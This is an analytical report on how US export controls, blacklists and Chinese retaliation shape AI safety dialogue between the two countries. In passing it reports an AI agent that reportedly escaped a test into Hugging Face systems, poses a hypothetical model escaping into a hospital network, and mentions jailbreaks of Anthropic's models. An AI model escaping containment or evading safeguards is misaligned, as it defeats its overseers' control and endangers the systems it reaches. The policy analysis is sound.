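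BIS was therefore restricting trade with two of the Chinese organisations that would be most useful to include in a safety dialogue. This does not disprove the American grounds for the restrictions, because a laboratory can work on safety and also sell to an army, as several American ones do.

How far a listing gets in the way of dialogue depends on what passes between the two sides. An American who deals with a listed body has to work through three questions:

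1. Is anything going to the listed body? The rules cover goods, software and technology, and "technology" includes technical know-how passed on in an email or in speech. They do not cover what the listed body sends back.
2. Do American export rules apply to it? Published information falls outside them, and so, for the most part, do openly published software and research that its authors intend to publish.
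3. If the rules do apply, does BIS grant a licence? For Zhipu, it starts from a presumption of denial.

| Activity with a listed laboratory | Lawful without a licence | Where a licence comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Risks, policy and published findings | Unpublished technical know-how, even if only spoken |
| Published research | Reading it, citing it, and writing papers together for publication | Private software or know-how supplied along the way |
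| Conferences | Attending, speaking and reviewing papers | Closed sessions that pass on unpublished know-how |
| Joint testing | Testing models that either side has published, and comparing publishable results | Handing over an unreleased model, private test software or chips |

So a diplomat or scientist may talk with Zhipu's staff about how AI systems fail, and an American laboratory may download and use Zhipu's open models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026) describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, helped to contain it. The Entity List did not prevent an American company from getting this help, because the list restricts exports to Zhipu and the help came from Zhipu.

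The listing matters most for joint testing. Governments have the most to gain from testing a model before its release, but an American company could not give Zhipu or BAAI an unreleased model without a licence.

### Caution beyond the law

Avoiding listed organisations altogether is easier than working through three questions, so the lawyers of a university, company or conference may prefer to do that. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the main annual meetings for AI research, nearly did so in March 2026.

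The conference's organisers, a foundation in California, had previously refused papers only from organisations on the Treasury's SDN list. On 23 March they published a handbook that extended the ban to institutions under American sanctions more broadly. It linked to a government database that included BIS's Entity List, according to *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported that those affected included Huawei and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk. At the previous conference, China had overtaken the United States in papers presented, and Tsinghua University had replaced Google as the largest contributor.

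The China Association for Science and Technology, the country's main federation of scientific societies, accused the NeurIPS organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). The association stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would support domestic meetings, or foreign ones that respected Chinese scholars. Some objectors were outside China. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no link to a listed institution, refused to review papers, The Transmitter reported.

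NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March, four days after publishing it. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, quoted its apology, which blamed a miscommunication with its own legal team. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, again excludes only SDNs and people or institutions affiliated with them. For those it treats peer review, editing and publishing as services that American law forbids. (The page also places OFAC in the State Department. It belongs to the Treasury, which gives some idea of how hard outsiders find these lists to tell apart.)

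Nobody in government appears to have asked for the wider ban. NeurIPS had applied the rule for one list to several others. The same thing happened in 2019, when the engineering society IEEE stopped Huawei's employees from reviewing papers after the company went on the Entity List. IEEE dropped the restriction within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

Washington faced a similar problem with technical standards. American companies had grown wary of committees that included Huawei's engineers, so in 2020 BIS allowed them to share some technology there, and the Biden administration later widened the exemption. An American agency can therefore exempt a useful kind of contact when it wants to. An exemption for AI safety testing would be harder to write because standards committees mostly produce documents for publication, and safety testing does not.

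Individual researchers describe being cautious about contact with universities and colleagues in China. Ren Mengye of New York University, who was communications chair of NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A computer science professor at an American public university said everyone overreacts to be on the safe side. His research is entirely public, but he still takes great care in dealing with colleagues in China.

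These are only a few people's impressions, but publication figures are consistent with them. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analysed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that joint US–Chinese work in AI peaked in 2019. The lists cannot explain all of the decline. The pandemic began just after the peak, which came more than five years before BIS listed Zhipu and BAAI. Researchers also mention visa restrictions and the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese descent.

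### The Pentagon's list in practice

The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies reaches better-known AI developers than the Entity List does, but its legal effects are weaker. An updated version appeared on the Federal Register's website on 13 February 2026 and was soon taken down. The notice that replaced it said only that an agency had asked for its withdrawal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026). The withdrawn version had added companies including Alibaba, Baidu, the car maker BYD, the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec and the sensor maker RoboSense.

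Caixin's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reported that the document then reappeared and vanished a second time on the evening of 14 February. The law firm WilmerHale mentions only one publication and deletion, which it calls unexplained. The February version also seemed to drop two memory-chip makers, CXMT and YMTC. When the Pentagon properly published the list on 8 June, it kept both and added all five companies named above.

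The Pentagon published the list in June, a few weeks after Trump met Xi in Beijing. No official has confirmed that the Pentagon held the list back to protect the summit. The timing fits that explanation, but a dispute over the two chipmakers would explain the February withdrawal just as well.

The Federal Register's final *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives brief reasons for its listings. It lists Alibaba and Baidu on identical grounds. It describes both as indirectly affiliated with the commission that manages state-owned companies, and counts both as contributors to military-civil fusion because of their affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CloudWalk's grounds include state ownership and the title of "Little Giant", a government award for smaller specialised firms. The entry for Qihoo 360, a cybersecurity company,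 cites an affiliation with the Ministry of State Security.

The industry ministry was one of the bodies China sent to Geneva. It regulates much of the technology sector, so nearly any large Chinese AI company will have dealings with it. American officials can point out that the ministry also oversees the defence industry agency, and that Congress wrote the test of ties to the ministry into the law. Still, such a tie is weak evidence that a company has built anything for the military, and the notice doesn't specify what Alibaba or Baidu is supposed to have built. Courts have so far generally deferred to the Pentagon on these designations, according to WilmerHale.

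A listing does not bar American officials and scientists from meeting Alibaba's engineers. The newsletter Geopolitechs argues that the larger effect comes from overcompliance, when multinational companies see a listed name and look for another supplier without checking what the law allows. It gives no examples of such companies.

In one documented case, the law itself caused a loss of contact. Congress barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies whose lobbyists also work for a listed firm. When the ban took effect at the end of June 2026, every lobbyist working for Alibaba dropped it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026), which was a sensible response from firms with defence clients. A federal judge gave Alibaba temporary relief in early July while she considered whether the measure was constitutional. On 26 October, a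 judge in San Jose ordered the administration to stop enforcing the ban against Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). A leading Chinese AI developer therefore had no lobbyists to speak for it in Washington for a few days, though its own staff were still free to do so.

### Limits on the Chinese side

China restricts its own researchers' contact with Americans, mostly through unpublished instructions. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The authorities feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, and that Washington might have an executive detained and use the case as leverage, as they believe it did in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request. People who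 did travel were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return.

The newspaper also reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to the AI summit in Paris that February. Many busy executives decline summits, and there is no public evidence that the guidance was his reason. But the guidance would be directly relevant to safety talks, because it covers the people who know how China's most advanced models behave.

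The dispute over NeurIPS shows that pressure on researchers' careers can also keep them away. Even after the organisers apologised, the science association maintained that it would not count papers accepted there in 2026 when it assessed scientists' work. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit anything, for fear that it would look "politically incorrect" and hurt them later. The Chinese response discouraged researchers for much longer than the four days in which the American conference had nominally excluded them, although it would probably not have happened without the conference's original mistake.

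The United States also puts up barriers. A 2020 presidential proclamation barred entry to many Chinese postgraduates and researchers with ties to military-civil fusion, a much firmer obstacle to a meeting than anything in the Entity List. Xiao blames neither government. She writes that Chinese and American researchers have a shrinking number of opportunities to meet, and that they should not have to fear for their future travel because they joined a technical discussion in good faith. She suggests meeting online or in third countries.

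Some meetings have gone ahead despite the listings. In June 2025, less than three months after it was listed, BAAI held its annual conference with Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, two of the best-known AI researchers in Canada, among the speakers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety met in Shanghai that July. No official US–Chinese meeting on AI is publicly known to have failed because of a company listing, and Zhipu and BAAI were listed too late to affect the Geneva talks. But a researcher who declines an invitation, or whom organizers think it unwise to invite, leaves no public record, so more conversations have probably been lost than the public evidence suggests.

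## How much can rivals tell each other about AI safety without giving technology away?

US law leaves American and Chinese scientists fairly free to discuss how AI systems fail. Deciding what to say is harder, because much of what makes an AI system safer can also make it more capable.

Testing whether a model could help someone break into a computer network requires realistic break-in tasks. Testers also need to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call "elicitation", because a model that fails only for lack of a good prompt may succeed with a more skilled user. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give an example. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their performance on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their models. So anyone who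 learns how a laboratory tests for a dangerous skill also learns something about how to produce it, and gains a way to measure progress.

Other safety techniques overlap with capability in different ways. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research institute RAND, gives three examples. The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. This works whatever the raters prefer, so it could instil Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. The second is a test of cyberattack skills, which developers could also use to train those skills into a model. The third is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A few discoveries there have inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful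 to Chinese developers because export controls leave them short of chips.

An army has little use for a system that fails unpredictably, so if China's AI became more reliable, China would probably use it in more places, including weapons. RAND worries that this could make China a stronger competitor, or lead its military to adopt systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable and might start a crisis.

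RAND also considers the objection that China's researchers will discover most of the same things anyway. It replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. That is a good reason to withhold a technique that mainly makes models more capable, but a weaker reason to withhold one that mainly makes them safer, because China would spend those months running the less safe systems that the United States wants to talk about.

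### The locks on nuclear warheads

The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s over the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. It shared basic designs with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have endangered Americans too. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away sensitive information about the weapons.

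American officials were less willing to share the locks with Pakistan. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, but the officials feared that Pakistan, with better control over its weapons, would keep them at a higher state of readiness and so raise the overall risk. RAND has the same worry about how owners of reliable AI would behave.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when the United States shared nuclear safety technology and when it did not, in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). He argues that willingness to share is not enough. The more complicated the technology, the more its transfer depends on experts who already know and trust each other, because much of the necessary know-how is never written down. RAND reads the history in the same way: earlier contact between experts helped the United States to cooperate with the Soviet Union, and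 a lack of it got in the way with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured sharing. (American and Chinese nuclear laboratories did build up contacts in the 1990s, but these ended with the decade.)

The two remaining explanations for Pakistan have different implications for AI. If American officials held back because they feared riskier deployment, more meetings between experts would not have changed their minds. If the trouble was that the experts hardly knew each other, a government that cuts off scientific contact today limits what it can share in a later emergency. A few cases involving one kind of device aren't enough to show which explanation is right. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because an engineer can fit a lock to a finished warhead, whereas human feedback is part of how developers make a model useful in the first place.

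### Which subjects leak least?

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguish two risks of unofficial meetings. One is proliferation, when a participant passes on information about how to build more dangerous systems. The other is unintentionally revealing how capable a country's systems already are, which can happen without any technical explanation. If a participant mentions that a company has begun testing its model for a particular dangerous skill, the others may conclude that the model is close to having it. A participant who keeps bringing up AI-designed biological weapons may give the same impression, rightly or wrongly.

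Guest and Williams therefore favour subjects that people can discuss using public information, such as lessons from regulation, "red lines" that no developer should cross, and published research on how accidents might happen. They also suggest some technical work that does little to make a single model more useful, such as keeping AI systems safe when they interact with each other. They illustrate this problem with the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when even fairly simple trading programs did real damage. But they accept that the talks would often be more productive if participants could also describe what they had seen in unreleased models.

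Bucknall and colleagues looked at technical work between governments as well as scientists. They asked whether cooperation in a given area could:

- advance the most capable AI systems anywhere
- improve the rival's capabilities relative to one's own
- expose secrets about other strategic technology
- give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software

They judged shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI to be less difficult than the other areas. Verification means checking something that a developer or government has already asserted, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, which usually reveals less than an open-ended examination would. They compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector in a data centre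 may learn about its security systems, and a rival that helps to build the checking software could secretly arrange to pass every check. Developing the software in public, with rewards for anyone who finds a flaw, would reduce the second risk.

Protocols are agreed procedures that mostly contain what both sides already know. An incident channel needs a common definition of an AI incident and rules on which details to report to whom, and protocols could include both.

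The authors thought shared infrastructure and evaluations (tests of what models can do) would be harder. Shared computers can be used to train dangerous models as well as to study safe ones. The risk of a joint evaluation depends on what it tests. Testing how often models produce false or biased content would reveal little of military value, but testing cyberattack skills could expose methods for drawing out a model's abilities and weaknesses in national networks.

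RAND is more cautious and says it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation. It prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. It thinks the United States could also learn from China here, because all three of China's existing AI regulations required some form of incident reporting. Neither RAND nor Bucknall and colleagues describe a case in which a safety exchange gave technology away. Their rankings are reasoned judgements about how the techniques work. They are most useful where they agree, and both put incident reporting among the lower risks.

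Siddiqui and colleagues started from what the two countries already say about AI. They collected 430 quotations from 44 government and company documents, read in the original languages, and rated the overlap between the American and Chinese positions on each subject as strong, moderate or weak. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including:

- the transparency of algorithms
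- the reliability of AI systems
- the need to involve many kinds of people in governing AI
- the use of AI itself to improve safety

Even when the two countries' documents agree on a subject, it may not be safe to discuss in detail. Both countries want reliable systems, but RAND fears that reliability would encourage military use. An earlier version of the study, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, excluded subjects that were too sensitive or tied up with existing tensions, so the method was not meant to find out whether the two sides could agree on those. The documents have also aged. The American ones include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

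After Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, the Chinese scholar Wang wrote in *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* that the two countries agreed on some basic principles for military AI but would make more progress on the social problems AI causes and on its use against crime and terrorism. Washington might find it awkward to discuss crime and terrorism because it has justified the chip controls partly by citing human rights abuses, and technology for catching criminals can also help a government watch its critics.

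### Mythos and the export order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced that its new model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. It said it would not release the model publicly, and gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their own systems first. By July the programme had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, and none of the organisations was Chinese.

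At a closed Track 2 meeting that the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic's staff for access to its Mythos model, and the company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* reports that the National Security Council reacted with alarm when it heard, and that American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. The officials were inferring that approval, and a defensive motive is also quite possible, since Chinese banks have as much reason as American ones to find the holes in their software. But the same people could also use the model to find holes in American software.

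A company can share what a model like Mythos finds without sharing the model. When a software maker publishes a fix for a flaw that Mythos discovered, Chinese users can install it too. Such fixes don't help with programs that only Chinese organisations use, and China still depends on what American companies choose to look for. In August, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) described private fear in China of a closed American model that the country could not use.

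On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that blocked sensitive requests about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later BIS ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. CNA's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

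*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips that train it. (The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have covered model weights.) The order applied to people inside the United States because export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export (a "deemed export").

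It is less clear what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) asks whether it was the weights, the act of answering a prompt or the capability itself. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a model's answers can themselves be controlled information, and that the company offering the model is probably the exporter, even if a user tricks the model into answering. It describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about military equipment. Every model produced information that probably fell under the arms export rules in at least one category, though nobody tested the information's accuracy by building anything.

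BIS did not publish the order, and accounts of the reason for it differ. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, meaning to get round its safeguards. Hoefer writes that the government acted after another company reported jailbreaking Mythos, and that a security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, later said the aim was to keep infrastructure safe. It is hard to settle whether the work was a jailbreak or defensive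 research because it can be both. A description of how a safeguard fails helps the developer repair it, but attackers can also use it until the repair is made.

The government soon partly relaxed its controls. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that these were more than 100 American companies and institutions. By the start of July the government had also lifted the controls on Fable 5. In mid-July MacCarthy and Schonander still described Mythos 5 as limited to approved users in the United States.

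Critics said the order had denied China very little. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that at least four other countries had hacking abilities close to America's, and that China had announced two or three programmes of its own with effects like those of Mythos. Hoefer calls this an "incremental-risk" argument, under which a government should control a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do. The alternative is to control any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of who else has it. Hoefer takes that approach seriously because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread, and proof that it was new may come too late. This approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't need to know what every foreign laboratory can do.

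The choice affects safety talks as well as sales. If officials judge by incremental risk, an American scientist could explain a safety technique that Chinese laboratories already use, because the explanation would tell them nothing new. If officials control every sensitive capability, even a widely known way of testing for cyberattack skills might look off limits. Orders based on nationality can also exclude people who work on safety inside American companies. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading laboratories are foreign-born and conclude that the order shut out most of the laboratories' engineers. That conclusion is slightly overstated, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, but the order must still have shut out a good number of engineers.

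### Ranking four disclosures

MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping Chinese access to American models off the agenda and having the two governments compare how each tests its own models. The governments planned to exchange testing practices in 2026, but what counts as a testing practice can range from a general description to working software.

Suppose an American laboratory finds that an unreleased model has escaped from a sealed test computer and entered a hospital's network through an unknown software flaw. The US government wants to tell the Chinese government. The table ranks four things it could send, from least to most useful to a rival trying to build or attack such systems.

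| What it sends | What Beijing learns | Rules that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warning: a model got into a hospital network, and these are the signs to look for | That an American model can do this, but little about how | Usually no export licence if it contains no controlled know-how; secrecy rules if it draws on intelligence |
| Test result: the model escaped in 7 of 20 trials | Roughly how capable the model is | Usually no export licence; secrecy rules if a security agency ran the test; company confidentiality |
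| Test method: the tasks, prompts and tools that led to the escape | How to bring out the skill and measure it | Possibly an export licence if unpublished; arms export rules if the tasks contain weapons data |
| Safeguard's code: the program that detects and blocks escapes | A working component, and where its blind spots are | Export rules on software if unpublished, depending on the type of code and who receives it |

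The order changes if Washington mainly fears revealing how advanced its models are. The test result then becomes the most sensitive item, and the safeguard's code may reveal less than the warning. The ranking also assumes a typical example of each item. Britain's AI safety institute publishes its testing software, Inspect, so sending a copy to Beijing would give nothing away. The code of an unpublished safeguard comes last because the recipient could run it privately thousands of times until they found an attack that the safeguard missed.

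A warning can become riskier to share as it becomes more useful. Chinese hospitals could protect themselves better if Washington named the software flaw, but naming it would also show Chinese hackers a way into American hospitals until the software maker had repaired it. Washington could share the signs of an attack immediately and details of the flaw after the repair.

Whether a licence is needed also depends on the recipient. A laboratory sending the safeguard's code privately to a listed company such as Zhipu might need a licence and would probably not get one. It could usually avoid this requirement by posting the code on a public website. The law can therefore make it easier to share something with the whole world than with Beijing alone. Publication works well for a definition of an AI incident, but it is a bad way to share a method for getting a model to hack into hospitals, because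 criminals could read it as easily as Chinese officials.

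## How did Chinese retaliation turn the controls into a matter for bargaining?

In August 2023, Gina Raimondo told Chinese officials that the United States did not negotiate on national security. China had just begun to restrict exports of two metals used in chips. Two years later, the United States suspended an export control for a year, and China suspended a set of its own controls in return.

China can respond to an American control by retaliating in kind, withholding goods that American companies need, or by cancelling meetings and refusing calls. It has done both since 2022, but over different grievances. Withholding goods gives Beijing something to trade, which encourages the two governments to bargain over minerals and chips together. Cutting off contact leaves them without a channel for talks, possibly during an emergency.

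### Metals for chips

On 3 July 2023, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium from August. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in fibre optics and infrared lenses. Three days earlier, after American pressure, the Netherlands had published its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines. MOFCOM cited national security and named no target, but later rounds of Chinese controls made it harder to believe that the timing was a coincidence.

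| American measure | Chinese measure | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2023: wider chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for graphite, used in batteries | 3 |
| 2 December 2024: rules on chipmaking tools and memory | 3 December 2024: near-total ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | 1 |
| 2 April 2025: tariffs on most countries, with especially high rates for China | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths | 2 |
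| 29 September 2025: blacklists extended to subsidiaries | 9 October 2025: rare earth rules that apply abroad | 10 |

MOFCOM's December 2024 announcement named the United States, unlike the licensing rules before it. Its first clause banned exports of any dual-use item to American military users or for military purposes. The second ruled out, "in principle", licences to export gallium, germanium, antimony or superhard materials such as industrial diamond to the United States, and set stricter checks on graphite. MOFCOM also threatened legal action against anyone in any country who passed the Chinese goods on to Americans, a demand similar to those the United States had been making of foreign companies for years.

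China began requiring licences for rare earth exports in April 2025 in response to American tariffs, but chips soon entered the same dispute. After trade negotiators agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May, the Commerce Department issued guidance warning companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules. According to CSIS, China responded by stopping rare earth exports entirely. Washington imposed controls on chip design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics, and suspended existing licences for machine tools and aircraft equipment. CSIS could find no clear security reason for the ethane control, which makes it the clearest case of a control imposed for leverage.

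The two sides settled in London in June. China promised to license rare earths for American companies, and the United States lifted the new controls. According to CSIS, the deal also included licensed sales of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip, and at least an implicit American promise not to issue new export controls on China. According to *Escalate or Stabilize?* by Larkin, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, Washington also welcomed back Chinese students after revoking their visas during the dispute. Companies still complained of delays on both sides.

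### The autumn of 2025

This peace lasted about three months. In mid-September the United States put 23 Chinese companies on the Entity List. China opened an anti-dumping investigation into American analogue chips and another into American discrimination against its chip industry. Trade talks in Madrid went ahead anyway and produced an outline agreement on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Larkin, writing soon afterwards, was hopeful about the negotiations because they had survived these and other setbacks, and mentioned that Washington was holding back a rule to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies.

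BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on 29 September. Until then, a listed company could buy through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) called this a significant loophole. The rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together owned at least 50 percent. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a firm and another owned 25 percent, the firm faced the same licence requirements as its owners. A significant minority stake was a "red flag" that obliged exporters to investigate. The Treasury already applied a similar test to its sanctions list.

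The rule had a sound enforcement purpose, since a company could otherwise escape the blacklist by registering a subsidiary. But it also made it harder to know which organisations the blacklist covered. An American laboratory planning to test models with a Chinese partner would have needed to check the partner's shareholders, and their shareholders, before sharing unpublished work. Lawyers who already avoided listed organisations would have had more reason to avoid Chinese organisations in general.

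MOFCOM complained that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies. BIS later estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that suspending the rule for a year would mean only 245 fewer licence applications. Both figures could be right. BIS usually starts from a presumption of denial for listed organisations, so most American suppliers would probably stop selling to an affected subsidiary rather than apply for a licence.

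China responded on 9 October with controls far broader than its earlier ones on minerals. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before shipping certain magnets and "target materials", which factories use to deposit thin films on chips, between countries outside China. The requirement applied if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A German company sending a $1,000 magnet assembly to Texas would need a licence if the assembly contained a dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium. The requirement also applied to items made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology.

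MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for military users, organisations on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those organisations. It would decide case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below or memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on items for research into AI with potential military uses. The law firm Jones Day (2025) described these provisions as China's version of the American foreign direct product rule and "de minimis" rule, the second of which covers foreign goods with more than a set share of American content. China had never before applied its export controls in this way to goods made abroad.

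The ministry officially described the mineral rules as a refinement of its export control system to protect peace and prevent proliferation, not as retaliation. It said that civilian buyers would get licences and that it had notified other governments beforehand. In the same answers, it used the word "countermeasures" for new fees on American-linked ships, which it described as passive defence against American port fees. Yet when a reporter asked about Trump's reaction to the mineral rules, the ministry listed what Washington had done in the 20 days after Madrid, including the Affiliates Rule. Rules this detailed probably took longer to write than the ten days since the Affiliates Rule, so China may well have prepared them in advance and used that rule as the occasion to issue them.

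Analysts cited by Michigan Public (2025) saw China's retaliation as an attempt to gain leverage before Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October. At first it seemed to backfire. On 10 October Trump announced a further 100 percent tariff and export controls on all critical software, and wrote that there seemed to be "no reason" to meet Xi. Fortune (2025) pointed out that he did not formally cancel the meeting. China's commerce ministry replied that the country did not want a trade war but was not afraid of one, and asked Washington to keep using the existing trade talks.

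American and Chinese officials kept the channel most directly involved in the dispute open throughout. American officials said they had proposed a telephone call after learning of the mineral rules, and that China had put it off. But Pekingnology's *Beijing, Washington had talks on trade "at the working level"* reported that the two sides held working-level talks on 13 October, three days after Trump's threat.

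### What Busan suspended

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) gives the American account of the deal. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and its port fees for a year from 10 November. It cut the tariffs it had imposed over fentanyl by 10 percentage points and kept other tariff increases on hold. China suspended the October mineral rules worldwide, as well as retaliatory tariffs and company listings it had introduced since March. It agreed to end investigations of American chip companies and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year for the next three years.

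The White House also announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, but it overstated the change by calling this the "de facto removal" of every control since 2023. China's formal suspension covered six announcements, all dated 9 October, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on Oct. 9* (2025). A separate order suspended the second clause of the December 2024 announcement. The rare earth licensing of April 2025 and the ban on supplying the American military stayed in place. A general licence makes exporting easier, but MOFCOM can stop issuing it. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep tracking the Chinese materials in their products because the legal framework remained intact.

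Washington's suspension of the Affiliates Rule was also temporary. Under the BIS order, the restrictions would return on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again. The two governments had mainly agreed to suspend measures from the previous few weeks, and the American chip rules of 2022, 2023 and 2024 were not part of the exchange.

### Cancelled talks

China had closed channels of contact before, over Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, the Foreign Ministry cancelled military talks between theatre commanders, between defence policy officials, and on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on drugs, crime and the return of illegal migrants. The two presidents did not agree to restore the military contacts until they met at Woodside 15 months later.

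The second case is closer to AI risk. American and Chinese officials held talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation in Washington in November 2023. On 17 July 2024 China's Foreign Ministry said that China had suspended discussions of another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. Six weeks later Wang Yi agreed with Jake Sullivan to arrange a second round of the AI dialogue. Beijing was therefore withholding nuclear talks because of the arms sales, but it accepted AI talks in principle while the chip controls were in force.

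China is not publicly known to have closed any security channel because of the chip controls. Four American measures offer some test of this:

- **October 2022.** Biden and Xi met in Bali five weeks after the first chip rules and agreed to resume climate talks. This is weak evidence, since China had already cancelled the main military talks that August and had fewer left to cancel.
- **October 2023.** The nuclear arms control talks took place less than three weeks after BIS tightened the rules, and the agreement to restore military contact followed at Woodside. China had good opportunities to refuse and took neither.
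- **December 2024.** China banned mineral exports to the United States the next day, with no announced break in security talks.
- **September 2025.** China issued the rare earth rules but went on talking about trade. Around the time of the Busan meeting, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, and said they had agreed to set up military channels.

The chip controls may still have contributed to refusals that Beijing explained in other ways. When Li Shangfu refused to meet Lloyd Austin, the Chinese scholar Zuo Xiying included technology limits among the things Washington should change. But the public pattern has been consistent over four years, and there are plausible reasons for it. Beijing treats Taiwan as a matter of sovereignty, and cancelling a meeting shows anger without requiring anything in exchange. Export controls harm China's commerce as well as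 its security, and restricting minerals lets China do comparable damage. China can also restore mineral supplies gradually in return for concessions, which is harder to do with cancelled talks.

### How diplomacy restrained the controls

The bargaining also slowed American regulation. Larkin reported that additions to the Entity List fell sharply after the London talks and that new export rules were put on hold, because neither government wanted to upset preparations for a presidential meeting. The Affiliates Rule broke that pause. CSIS wrote in 2026 that after Busan, all American export control actions that could be seen to affect China had "effectively been paused". The pause was not a published commitment, and it did not prevent the Pentagon from adding 65 names to its own list of military companies in June.

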